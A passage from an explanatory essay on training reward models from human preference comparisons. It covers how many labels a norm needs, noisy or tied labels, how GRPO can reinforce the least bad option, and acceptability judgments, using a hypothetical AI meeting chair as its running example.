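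Developers can try to identify labellers who guess. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates the true preferences and each labeller's reliability together, allowing for the difficulty of the comparisons. It should identify someone who clicks at random. But the method infers the true preferences from the labels, so it would count a misreading that most labellers share as a true preference. It might also give a low reliability score to the only labeller who regularly notices when a participant has tried to speak.

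Ghafouri and colleagues accept that better noise models can help, but argue that researchers still need to find out why the answers vary, because guessing and a badly worded question need different remedies. They leave open whether filtering labels by consistency improves the resulting reward model.

Repeating some labels is a cheap way to check consistency. In one example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. The repeats would help to identify labellers who guess. Developers could interview some of the others about how they chose, to find out whether they take "respectful" to mean "polite".

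## How many labelled comparisons are needed?

Leike and colleagues claimed that reward modelling could suit any ethical view, provided people supply enough feedback. The amount needed depends partly on how evenly people are split. A few labels are enough to detect a preference that almost everyone shares, but detecting a slight majority preference can take thousands. Reward models reduce the number needed by applying what they learn from one pair of remarks to others, which works well only if the norm is fairly regular.

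### One pair of remarks

Suppose a developer wants to know whether most people prefer the plain correction of Omar's budget figure or the padded one, and asks n people chosen at random. The share who pick the plain remark will differ from the true share by chance. When people are almost evenly split, the difference is at most 1.96 × 0.5 / √n in 95% of samples. To tell which remark is ahead, the developer needs this margin to be no larger than d, the distance between the true share and an even split. Solving for n gives

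n = 0.96 / d²

If people split 75–25, d is 0.25 and about 15 labels are enough. A 55–45 split takes 384 labels, and a 51–49 split takes 9,604.

With that many labels, the more popular remark will get the majority about 97.5% of the time. But about half of all samples will be closer to even than the true split, and their results won't be statistically significant. A developer who wants an 80% chance of a significant result needs about twice as many labels, or roughly 785 for a 55–45 split.

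Near-ties are bad at revealing which remark is better, but good at revealing how far apart the scores are. The table shows both, assuming that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula:

| True split | Labels needed to tell which is ahead | True gap in scores | 95% range for the gap from 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 9,604 | 0.04 | −0.35 to 0.43 |
| 55–45 | 384 | 0.20 | −0.19 to 0.59 |
| 75–25 | about 15 | 1.10 | 0.65 to 1.55 |
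| 95–5 | about 5 | 2.94 | 2.05 to 3.84 |

If 100 labels split 51–49, they place the gap between the two remarks within about 0.4 points of its true value, but that range includes zero, so either remark could be ahead. A 95–5 split shows clearly which remark is ahead, but the range is more than twice as wide. The labels barely distinguish a large gap from a very large one, because raising the gap from 3 to 4 only changes the predicted share from 95% to 98%.

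It may seem not to matter who wins a near-tie, since choosing the slightly worse remark once does little harm. But training enlarges small gaps, including those that arise by chance. Suppose people prefer asking Jonas to take the minutes over asking Mei, by 51 to 49. An unlucky sample of 100 labels could put the gap at 0.35 points in the wrong direction. With β at 0.1 and the two requests equally likely at the start, the best policy would then ask Mei 97% of the time. (A 51–49 split could also hide two groups with strong opposite views, which the formula can't distinguish from general indifference.)

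Near-ties seem to be common in real data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to score the chosen and rejected replies in several public datasets. In one, HelpSteer, the score differences clustered around zero, which suggests that most of its pairs contain replies of similar quality.

Some inconsistency between labels is useful, though. Suppose one way of chairing a discussion always goes decently, while a riskier way goes brilliantly half the time and terribly the other half. Labellers who always pick the better meeting would rank brilliant above decent and decent above terrible, but developers couldn't tell from this ranking whether a brilliant meeting is worth the risk of a terrible one. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the best policy can be impossible to identify if labellers choose without any noise,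 or if developers don't know how the noise depends on the gap in scores. The Bradley-Terry formula specifies that relationship, so developers can calculate the gap from a 75–25 split, but the result will be wrong if many of the 25% were guessing.

### Learning from many pairs at once

Few developers would pay for 384 labels on every pair of remarks. They don't need that many, because different pairs share features, such as whether a remark points out somebody's mistake in front of others. If the reward model learns from one set of meetings how much that feature matters, it can apply the result to other meetings.

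Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how the error shrinks in a simple case. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ C · √( (k + log(1/δ)) / n )

where k is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The error is the typical difference between the estimated and true score gaps, averaged over the pairs in the data. For a 95% guarantee, log(1/δ) is about 3. Ignoring that term, twice as many features require twice as many comparisons, and halving the error requires four times as many.

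The bound assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows, and that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Neither assumption is quite true of a real reward model, which also adjusts its features during training. The bound also assumes a limit on the size of the scores, and C depends heavily on this limit. In the full version of the bound, allowing scores between −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee by about 19. This is a problem for norms, which need a wide range of scores because a remark that almost everybody finds humiliating should score far below a polite one. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the actual error may be much smaller.

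A small average error doesn't ensure good behaviour. For any number of comparisons, Zhu and colleagues can construct a case with only four possible actions in which a policy that picks the highest estimated score does badly on average. This happens because some actions rarely appear in the data. If a strange remark appears in only one comparison and happens to win, it may get a high score that nothing else in the data corrects. Their remedy, called pessimism, is to lower an option's score when there is little data about it. They regard InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the starting model as a rough version of the same idea.

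More labels may not help if they compare the wrong pairs. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the same kind of reward and proved that no algorithm can reliably find the best actions if the compared pairs don't cover the differences that matter. For example, if no fire alarm went off in any of the meetings compared, even a million comparisons would leave the weight of a fire alarm undetermined.

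Chen and Tan found that when the pairs do cover those differences, the expected loss from choosing wrong actions falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. This is much faster than the square-root rate in the worst-case bound, but it slows when the best action is only slightly better than the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) builds on the work of Pukdee and colleagues, who likewise traced the difficulty of learning from limited data to how clear the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the options.

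### Ten facts about a meeting

Suppose the chair of a meeting has to decide whether to interrupt the person speaking, and ten yes-or-no facts bear on the decision. Five are about the speaker: whether they are senior, are new, have already had more than a fair share of the time, were cut off earlier by somebody else, or have made an error that others are about to rely on. The other five are about the situation: whether somebody else is trying to speak, the meeting is running late, the group has agreed to strict time limits, the subject is personal, or a fire alarm has gone off.

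If the facts act separately, each one raises or lowers the score of interrupting, relative to waiting, by a fixed amount. The reward model then needs about ten weights and a starting value. A comparison in which the meeting is running late and Ruth is speaking also provides information about meetings that are running late when Omar is speaking. A few hundred or a few thousand comparisons might well be enough.

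If all ten facts interact, the model can't apply what it learns about one combination to another, so it has to learn each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations separately. With 15 labels per combination, which is enough for 75–25 splits, the total is 15,360 labels. With 384 per combination, for 55–45 splits, it is 393,216. Ten more facts would raise the number of combinations to over a million.

Real norms probably lie between these extremes. Running late may be a reason to interrupt Ruth but not Mei, whom Jonas has already cut off twice, so lateness interacts with how the others have treated the speaker. If facts interact only in pairs, the ten facts have 45 possible interactions, which makes 55 weights besides the starting value. By the square-root bound, learning 55 weights takes about five times as many comparisons as learning ten. The fire alarm is a harder case because it overrides the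 other nine facts.

The exceptions also tend to be rare. If an alarm goes off in one meeting in a thousand, 100,000 comparisons from randomly chosen meetings will include about 100 with an alarm, too few to cover the 512 combinations of the other nine facts. Developers can write such cases themselves. They can also rely on the language model from which the reward model starts, since its training text probably included advice to leave a burning building. This prior knowledge may greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but nobody can calculate the reduction from the formula.

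### The sizes of real datasets

Published datasets range from a few thousand comparisons to tens of millions. Askell and colleagues had only 5,000 human comparisons for their 2021 experiments, according to *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used 15 million pairs from an online forum along with three smaller public datasets, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million pairs and trained their main models on 26 million of them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, replaced the labellers with a large reward model so they could vary the amount of data freely.

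| Data | Year | Comparisons | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | 2021 | 5,000 | People |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | About 100,000 | An AI system |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | About 7,000 | Trained annotators |
| RLHFlow | 2024 | About 800,000 | Mixed sources |
| Moshi's training on timing and content | 2025 | 93,490 | An AI judge and a program |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | 15 million | Votes by forum users |
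| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | 26 million | Mostly AI systems, guided by human labels |
| Aouad and colleagues | 2026 | Up to 300,000 | A large reward model |

The largest datasets get their size from AI judges or from votes that people had already cast for other reasons, not from millions of careful human judgments. HelpSteer2's trained annotators produced about 7,000 comparisons, fewer than the 9,604 labels needed to identify the majority preference on a single pair where people split 51–49.

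### WorldPM and the subjective tests

Wang and colleagues took their 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of websites where users answer questions and vote on the answers. Each pair contains two answers to the same question, and the one with more net votes counts as preferred. The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on increasing amounts of this data, then measured how well the models predicted preferences in 12 test sets.

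Adversarial tests pair a good answer with one that looks fine but contains an error, misses the point or leaves something out. Models of every size improved steadily on these tests with more training data. On objective tests, such as mathematics and coding, the largest model improved consistently, while the smallest failed to generalise to any of them. On subjective tests, more data brought no clear improvement at any size. The preferences in the subjective tests came from users of a public chatbot comparison site, from HelpSteer2's annotators and from GPT-4.

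Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to style. Early in training, the models relied too much on length and formatting to predict which answer people had preferred. With more data they relied on these less, but some subjective tests reward long, heavily formatted answers, so a model could improve in other ways and still score no better. When the researchers adjusted the scores for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on most subjective tests.

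But style can't be the whole explanation. The adjustment hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, where more training data hadn't helped either. Even after the adjustment, results improved with a larger model but not with more data, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. They suspect that the preferences of StackExchange voters conflict with those in the tests in other ways. This seems plausible, since more votes from one group needn't improve predictions about another.

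The subjective tests mostly measured which answer was better overall, and none measured whether a chair divides work fairly, so they don't show that fairness and respect are too subjective to be learned from more comparisons. StackExchange data was also of some use outside its own subjects. In a test with 800,000 training pairs for each model, one trained only on the mathematics site predicted general human preferences about as well as one trained on all of StackExchange (62.9% against 62.8%).

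Another of their results may matter more for norms. Voters usually preferred the longer of two answers, and the model's accuracy on those pairs was already 82% early in training. On pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer, its accuracy started at 57% and improved slowly for the rest of training. A reward model for the chair might similarly learn "don't interrupt" from its first few thousand comparisons but need most of the remaining data to learn when interrupting is right.

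### What more data buys

Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the comparisons mattered more than their number. In an early experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the training data did not improve on their initial model. But a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

Labellers who had more help improved the model more. The starting model averaged 71.0 points across a set of benchmarks. When labellers saw only the conversation and the two replies, their labels raised the score to 71.4. When they also had notes on what to look for in each case, it rose to 72.1, and with a full procedure that included a search engine and other tools, it rose to 74.2. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better to give labellers the whole transcript and more time than to collect twice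 as many hurried choices.

Liu and colleagues' final 8-billion-parameter model predicted the choices of chatbot users 77.3% of the time, compared with 62.2% for its predecessor. This is a considerable improvement on a kind of subjective preference for which Wang and colleagues found no benefit from more data. Taking the data from more than 40 public sources instead of one forum may have helped. At one stage, however, Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified comparisons. Such a filter could discard a minority's view of what is rude along with mistakes.

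Aouad and colleagues measured the returns to data more precisely. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true judge and trained much smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. They had 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and used a small reward model to pick the best of N responses. They repeated this for different values of N and recorded the highest average score that the true judge gave the picks.

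This highest score grew extremely slowly, roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were strictly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion, comparisons. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the real figure would differ. Log M without the square root fits the data almost as well, and both fit far better than √M. Under either fit, each further improvement requires many times more data than the last.

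This is consistent with the square-root bound because the two results measure different things. Zhu and colleagues describe how quickly the errors in the estimated scores shrink, while Aouad and colleagues describe how good a response the policy can find by searching through more candidates. The best of 8,000 responses isn't much better than the best of 4,000, even to someone who can judge them perfectly.

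Their analysis can also guide the choice of drift penalty. With few comparisons, the policy should stay close to the starting model, because searching harder mostly finds responses that the reward model overrates. The permitted drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a typical prompt. For the chair, 300,000 comparisons about poems and computer code may add very little to that number.

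The experiment was cleaner than any with people would be, because the judge was a single model with consistent preferences. Aouad and colleagues also added noise drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the same slow growth remained. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### How many people should judge each item?

A developer with money for 10,000 labels could buy one label on each of 10,000 pairs or 100 labels on each of 100 pairs. Most recent research on this choice concerns evaluation, which compares two finished systems to find the better one, so its numbers don't apply directly to training.

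In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated ratings based on real datasets, including tweets and comments rated for offensiveness or toxicity. They compared a system that matched the human ratings with a slightly worse one, and checked how often the difference was statistically significant. Five to ten ratings per item were often too few. When they measured each system's average error, they needed at least 25 raters per item with 1,000 items, and for a fixed total number of ratings, up to 100 raters per item could give more reliable results. But when they only counted which system came closer to the human ratings on each item, having more items and fewer raters per item worked better.

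These simulations treated every rating as independent, although the same people usually rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption makes results look more certain than they are. In one dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. If four colleagues each label 1,000 meetings, the developer has 4,000 labels but only four people's views of what is rude.

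The advice for judging translations is the opposite. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends one rater per item, so that a fixed budget covers as many items as possible. It also recommends that the same rater judge every system's translation of a given document, so that a lenient rater's scores don't favour one system. The raters in the study were professional translators marking errors. Two raters often ranked the systems differently on a single document, but their rankings were much more alike across all the documents they shared, so covering more documents helped more than having a second person rate each one. Riley and colleagues warn that other tasks may need a different balance.

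For training, Homan and colleagues cite work from 2014 suggesting that labelling more items once is usually more useful than labelling fewer items repeatedly. This makes sense for the chair if most of the uncertainty is about which of the 1,024 combinations warrant an interruption. But with only one label per pair, the developer can't tell whether a surprising choice reflects an exception to the norm, a minority view or a slip. A sensible compromise is to spread most of the labels widely and repeat some on the pairs where the reward model's predictions are least certain.

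### Getting a number for one norm

None of these results gives a general number of comparisons for teaching a norm. A rule that people agree on and depends on a few separate facts might take hundreds, while one with many exceptions and close calls might take hundreds of thousands. The number also depends on what the language model has already learned and how many violations the developer will tolerate.

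A developer could measure how many comparisons are needed for one norm in one group. For the rule about interruptions, the developer would write transcripts of meetings that vary the ten facts independently, including many with fire alarms. People who know the group's habits would read the full transcripts and say whether the chair should interrupt or wait. The developer would then train reward models on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of these comparisons, several times at each size because small samples vary a lot. The developer would test the models on combinations of facts that never appeared in training and record results for ordinary cases and exceptions separately, because a model that always favours waiting could still have a good average score.

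The test alone would need nearly 13,000 labels. Measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within 2 points takes about 860 test meetings, and finding the majority answer for each meeting takes about 15 labels, even if people split 75–25. At $0.50 per label, as in the earlier example, the test would cost about $6,500 and the 100,000 training comparisons another $50,000.

The developer could then plot accuracy against the number of comparisons and see how many are needed to reach, say, 90% on the exceptions. A policy trained with each reward model should also chair some new meetings, because it may make remarks that none of the comparisons covered. If accuracy stops rising well below the rate at which people agree with each other, buying more of the same labels is unlikely to help, and the developer should check whether the transcripts leave out something the labellers know.

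## What happens when all the options are equally bad?

A comparison always has a winner, even when both remarks are terrible. Suppose Omar misquotes the budget and 100 labellers choose between two ways of correcting him:

"Omar, do you ever read anything before you speak?"

"Omar, even Jonas knows that's last year's figure."

Another 100 labellers choose between two polite corrections:

"That was last year's figure; this year we have 12,000."

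"Small correction, Omar: this year's figure is 12,000."

If 100 labellers compare two insulting remarks, then two that aren't insulting, and 73 prefer the upper remark in each pair, the fitted scores will differ by about 1 point within each pair. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, not their absolute level, so the developer can't tell from the labels which pair was insulting.

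Other comparisons can distinguish equally bad options from equally good ones. If 95% of labellers prefer a polite correction to an insulting one, the reward model learns to score insults about 3 points lower. But this requires labellers to have compared insulting remarks with polite ones. Even then, the scores only rank the remarks and don't set a minimum that a remark must reach before the chair should say it.

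### Rewarding the least bad remark

Some training algorithms would ignore that point even if the developer knew it. A widely used one, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy answer the same prompt several times and grades each output against the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the formula:

advantage = (score − group mean) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

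Suppose the chair produces four insulting corrections, and the developer has somehow arranged the scores so that anything below zero is unacceptable. The group mean is −4.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.11:

| Score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | +0.15 | +1.34 |
| −4.1 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| −4.2 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| −4.3 | −0.15 | −1.34 |

Training therefore reinforces the least bad insult. Subtracting the mean hides that all four remarks are unacceptable, and dividing by the standard deviation hides that they are almost equally bad. Scores of 4.3, 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0 would produce the same four advantages, and so would −4, −14, −24 and −34.

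Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this in *CoRPO*, where they trained a language model to judge which of two answers to a programming or mathematics problem was correct. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the outputs were failures with a positive advantage. In one example, the model favoured the wrong answer and scored −1, but received an advantage of +0.125 because its group averaged −1.125.

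Reinforcing the least bad option is sometimes right. If a fire alarm goes off while Mei is speaking, every way of interrupting her is a little rude, and the chair should learn to use the least rude one. Reinforcing the least bad option is a mistake when a better remark exists and the policy hasn't produced it, but the four scores are the same in both cases.

Better samples would help. Replacing the remark that scored −4.3 with a polite one scoring +1 would lower the least bad insult's advantage from +1.34 to −0.53. A policy that is polite 5% of the time produces at least one polite remark in 19% of groups of four and 56% of groups of sixteen.

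Occasional politeness may not be enough at first, though. Suppose the four insults are equally likely and together make up the other 95% of outputs. In groups of four, the least bad insult still gets an average advantage of about +0.85, because dividing by the standard deviation inflates the tiny differences in groups that contain only insults. Without that division, the average would be slightly negative. The polite remark is also reinforced whenever it appears, and once it makes up more than about a quarter of the outputs, the insult's average advantage turns negative. So training can recover if the policy produces the polite remark often enough for it to appear in the groups.

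The drift penalty slows the process. If the four insults start out equally likely, the best policy for the raw scores picks the least bad one 29% of the time with β at 1, and 64% of the time with β at 0.1. But dividing the scores by 0.11 makes the gaps between them about nine times larger, so the same penalty restrains the policy much less. The penalty also does little to help if the starting model is rude.

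Garg and colleagues' remedy is an absolute threshold, set at the lowest acceptable score. When the group mean falls below the threshold, their method compares outputs with the threshold instead. With a threshold of 0, all four insults get negative advantages, so training makes them all less likely, although it doesn't teach the chair what to say instead. When they trained a model on programming problems, their method did slightly better than GRPO on mathematics (90.1% against 88.8%) and slightly worse on programming (87.2% against 87.8%), counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

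*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) reports that an absolute baseline significantly lowered performance on mathematics and made training unstable. This doesn't clearly contradict Garg and colleagues, whose method returns to the group mean once the average output is acceptable. A more serious limitation for norms is that their method needs a score that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, which a reward model fitted only to comparisons of the chair's remarks doesn't provide. They intend the method for tasks where correctness is objective.

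### What a tie adds

Developers could give labellers a third option, the tie, for two outputs that seem equally good or equally bad. The Bradley-Terry formula has no room for ties, but statisticians extended it decades ago. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that judges declare a tie when a difference is too small for them to perceive. With p(A) and p(B) as the strengths of the two outputs, their model is

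P(A wins) = p(A) / ( p(A) + ν · p(B) )

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) · p(A) · p(B) / [ ( p(A) + ν · p(B) ) · ( p(B) + ν · p(A) ) ]

where a larger ν means more ties, and ν = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Davidson proposed a different model in 1970, which keeps the odds between the two outputs equal to the ratio of their strengths:

P(A wins) = p(A) / ( p(A) + p(B) + δ · √( p(A) · p(B) ) )

P(tie) = δ · √( p(A) · p(B) ) / ( p(A) + p(B) + δ · √( p(A) · p(B) ) )

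Here δ sets how common ties are. With ν at 3 and δ at 2, equally strong outputs tie half the time in both models. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, the predictions are:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 75% | none | 25% |
| Rao-Kupper | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Davidson | 40.2% | 46.4% | 13.4% |

In Davidson's model, A still wins three times as often as B, so discarding ties would leave the Bradley-Terry odds unchanged. In Rao and Kupper's model, A wins five times as often as B.

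Forcing a choice distorts the scores if labellers see ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assumed that people follow the Rao-Kupper model and guess when they would rather declare a tie. In the example above, the 40% of ties would then split evenly between the outputs, so A would win 70% of the time. The fitted gap would be log(70/30), or 0.85, while the true gap is log 3, or 1.10.

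Liu, Ge and Zhu corrected for this when training a small language model on ordinary comparisons. Two larger models rated its answers better than those of a model trained without the correction 56% and 54% of the time, excluding cases they rated equal. Another experiment used tie labels from the same two larger models because human tie labels were scarce and expensive. One model labelled 847 of more than 160,000 comparisons as ties and the other labelled 3,553, so their standards for a tie clearly differed.

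In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied translation and summarisation using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers often discard pairs of similar quality before such training, and the results suggest why. Adding near-ties to ordinary DPO, with one output marked as the winner, made the models worse. When they instead labelled the same pairs as ties and used either of two DPO variants that allow for ties, performance held up and the policy stayed closer to its starting point.

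Training only on pairs with a clear winner also made the models overconfident. For the great majority of new pairs of Chinese-to-English translations chosen for their similar quality, the model gave one translation a nearly 100% chance of winning. A model trained this way to chair meetings might strongly prefer either "Let's move on" or "Let's continue", even though they mean much the same thing.

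These experiments are good evidence that ties are worth keeping, but not that tie labels would keep the chair from being rude. To make a tie for translation, Chen, Yang and colleagues generated 32 translations of a sentence and took the two different ones with the closest quality scores, so both could be excellent or both dreadful. Liu, Ge and Zhu asked their labelling models whether two responses were "equally good", wording that fits poorly when both responses are insults.

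The tie models have the same limitation. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) point out in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that Davidson's model depends only on relative strengths. So does Rao and Kupper's. If the strengths were 0.003 and 0.001 instead of 3 and 1, every percentage in the table would stay the same. A tie between two insults would therefore train the reward model in the same way as a tie between two courtesies.

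### The "both are bad" button

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing answers from two anonymous chatbots, can vote for either answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters declared a tie 18.7% of the time and called both answers bad 17.0% of the time. If the site had offered only a single button for ties, nearly half of the votes without a winner could have hidden the voter's view that both answers were bad.

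Calculating a ranking in the usual way discards the complaint again. Chen, Zheng and Zhu counted both kinds of vote as half a win for each side when they rated the chatbots. This is reasonable for ranking chatbots, but a developer who did the same with the chair's remarks would lose the information from the extra button.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a draw shows that two chatbots are equally good. In three arena datasets, 30% to 40% of votes were draws. Ignoring draws when updating the chatbots' ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but hardly more likely when the chatbots had similar ratings.

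Their explanation is that any chatbot can answer an easy question, so a draw there depends more on the question than on the chatbots. A tie between two of the chair's remarks is better evidence, because the labeller is judging those remarks rather than the general ability of two systems. But many ties may come from moments when almost any remark would do, such as opening the meeting, and these would teach the chair little about correcting Omar.

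### Equal or incomparable?

A labeller may also declare a tie because the options are too different to rank. Suppose the expenses are due tomorrow, and only Jonas and Mei have access to the accounts. Jonas has a strong claim to be spared after the last two years, but Mei has promised this evening to her child. The chair has to pick one of them, and a conscientious labeller can't say which choice is worse.

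We can test whether the two choices are equally bad by improving one of them slightly. Suppose the team buys Jonas lunch if he does the expenses, which makes doing them slightly better for him. If the original choices were exactly equal, the labeller should now prefer giving the work to Jonas, so if the labeller still can't choose, the original choices weren't equal.

Joseph Raz used this small-improvement test in the 1980s to identify options that cannot be compared, which philosophers call incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses it to argue that two options, such as a career in accounting and one in skydiving, can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par".

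The labeller's hesitation may have other explanations. One option may be better without the labeller knowing it, perhaps because the transcript leaves out that Mei's sister could look after the child. Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, denies that ignorance explains the cases she has in mind, but it must explain some real labels. Or the word "worse" may be too vague to settle such a close case. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the test can't distinguish this vagueness from incomparability. Chang grants that the test alone doesn't rule out vagueness, and argues against that explanation separately.

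A developer can use the test without settling this dispute. If facts are missing, the labeller needs a better transcript. If the options are exactly equal, tossing a coin would be justified. If lunch makes no difference and the labeller has all the facts, the chair should probably explain the difficulty and ask Jonas and Mei, since neither a coin toss nor a slightly higher score gives the loser a reason for the decision.

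Scores can't represent such a case. Suppose labellers split evenly between giving the expenses to Jonas and giving them to Mei, and 95% prefer giving them to Jonas with lunch to giving them to him without it. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that 95% will also prefer Jonas with lunch to Mei. If labellers split evenly on that pair too, no set of scores fits all three results. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best fit puts Mei's score midway between the scores for Jonas with and without lunch. The reward model would then predict that two thirds of labellers prefer Mei to Jonas without lunch, and that two thirds prefer Jonas with lunch to Mei. The labels show neither majority, but with a small β the policy would act on both almost every time.

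Developers should put all three comparisons to the same people, since an even split can also hide two opposed camps.

### Labelling each remark separately

Acceptability labels deal with the problem of the two insults directly, because a labeller can say no to both insults and yes to both courtesies:

| Pair | Forced choice | Choice with a tie option | Acceptability labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally rude remarks | Even split | Often a tie | No, no |
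| Two equally polite remarks | Even split | Often a tie | Yes, yes |
| Expenses to Jonas or to Mei | Even split | Often a tie | Depends on the labeller |

As with the safety labels in *Safe RLHF*, a similar judgment can fix where zero lies. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a model in which labellers may reject all the candidates, and rejection has a score of 0. For two remarks, this gives

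P(reject both) = 1 / ( 1 + e^r(A) + e^r(B) )

If two insults score −4.0 and −4.1, labellers reject both 97% of the time. If two courtesies score 4.0 and 3.9, they reject both 1% of the time. Labellers who choose one split about 52 to 48 in each case, so comparisons alone would not show that one pair is bad and the other good. The zero point on this scale could also serve as the threshold that Garg and colleagues' method needs.

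Using the yes-or-no labels directly as the reward would stop GRPO from reinforcing the least bad insult. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) explains that if every output in a group fails, every advantage is zero and training changes nothing. The chair would then learn nothing from the four insults, which is better than learning to prefer one of them but won't make it polite. It would also learn nothing from groups in which every remark is acceptable, so training wouldn't move it from a passable correction to a kind one.

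People often accept several answers when the question allows it. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants about 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt came with three responses written by language models, and three participants judged whether each response was acceptable. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one of the three responses.

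For 85 of the prompts, or 79%, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. A method that keeps only the most widely accepted response would discard the others. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business communication. For 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for most accepted, so picking a winner would have required an arbitrary rule.

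Chua and colleagues call this "hidden consensus", but the 79% is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they judged (625 of 963). If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The 79% therefore mainly shows that participants were easy to satisfy. Their written reasons are better evidence that they considered the content, though Chua and colleagues present only a few examples.

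The study does show how much information a forced choice can hide. If participants had been allowed only one response each, every prompt would have produced votes for a winner and against responses that people found acceptable. The study provides much less evidence about bad options, because participants rejected all three responses in only 6 of 321 cases. A test for the chair would need prompts where every candidate remark is rude or unfair.

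Acceptability labels also have a weakness, because people's standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that the share of "both are bad" votes for pairs of unchanged chatbots rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers started out harsher than earlier ones. The trend remained after controlling for changes in the prompts and the website. Yet in 2024, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger chatbot about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

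This is probably because better chatbots raised people's expectations, although the data can't separate this effect from other changes over the same months. A team used to a tactful chair might similarly reject a correction it would have accepted a year earlier. Pooling labels from both years would then mix two standards.

Developers can reduce this problem by having people regularly judge some outputs that never change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the shift in standards from other pairs of unchanged chatbots and subtracted it, which cut the average trend for a chatbot from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They warn that some of the shift may be worth keeping, because people's needs may have changed. For example, if the team now expects more tact, the chair should meet the new standard.

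They recommend asking for both a forced choice and a separate judgment of acceptability. This suits the chair, which sometimes has to act when every option is bad. A labeller could reject giving the expenses to either Jonas or Mei, but still say which would be less bad if the deadline left no alternative. The developer could then add a third option to the next round of labels, such as asking for a day's extension so that Omar and Ruth can get access to the accounts and share the work.

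## What happens when labellers disagree about what is right?

Two careful labellers can choose different remarks without disagreeing about what is right. Suppose one prefers the plain correction of Omar's budget figure and the other prefers the padded one, in which the speaker thanks him and asks whether the figure is the latest. They may have understood the task differently, with one judging clarity and the other tact. They may have assumed different facts, with one picturing a colleague who misquotes figures every week and the other a newcomer. They may apply different standards, if both want Omar treated with respect but only one thinks a public correction is disrespectful. Or they may hold opposed moral views, for example about whether a junior colleague deserves the same consideration as the head of department.

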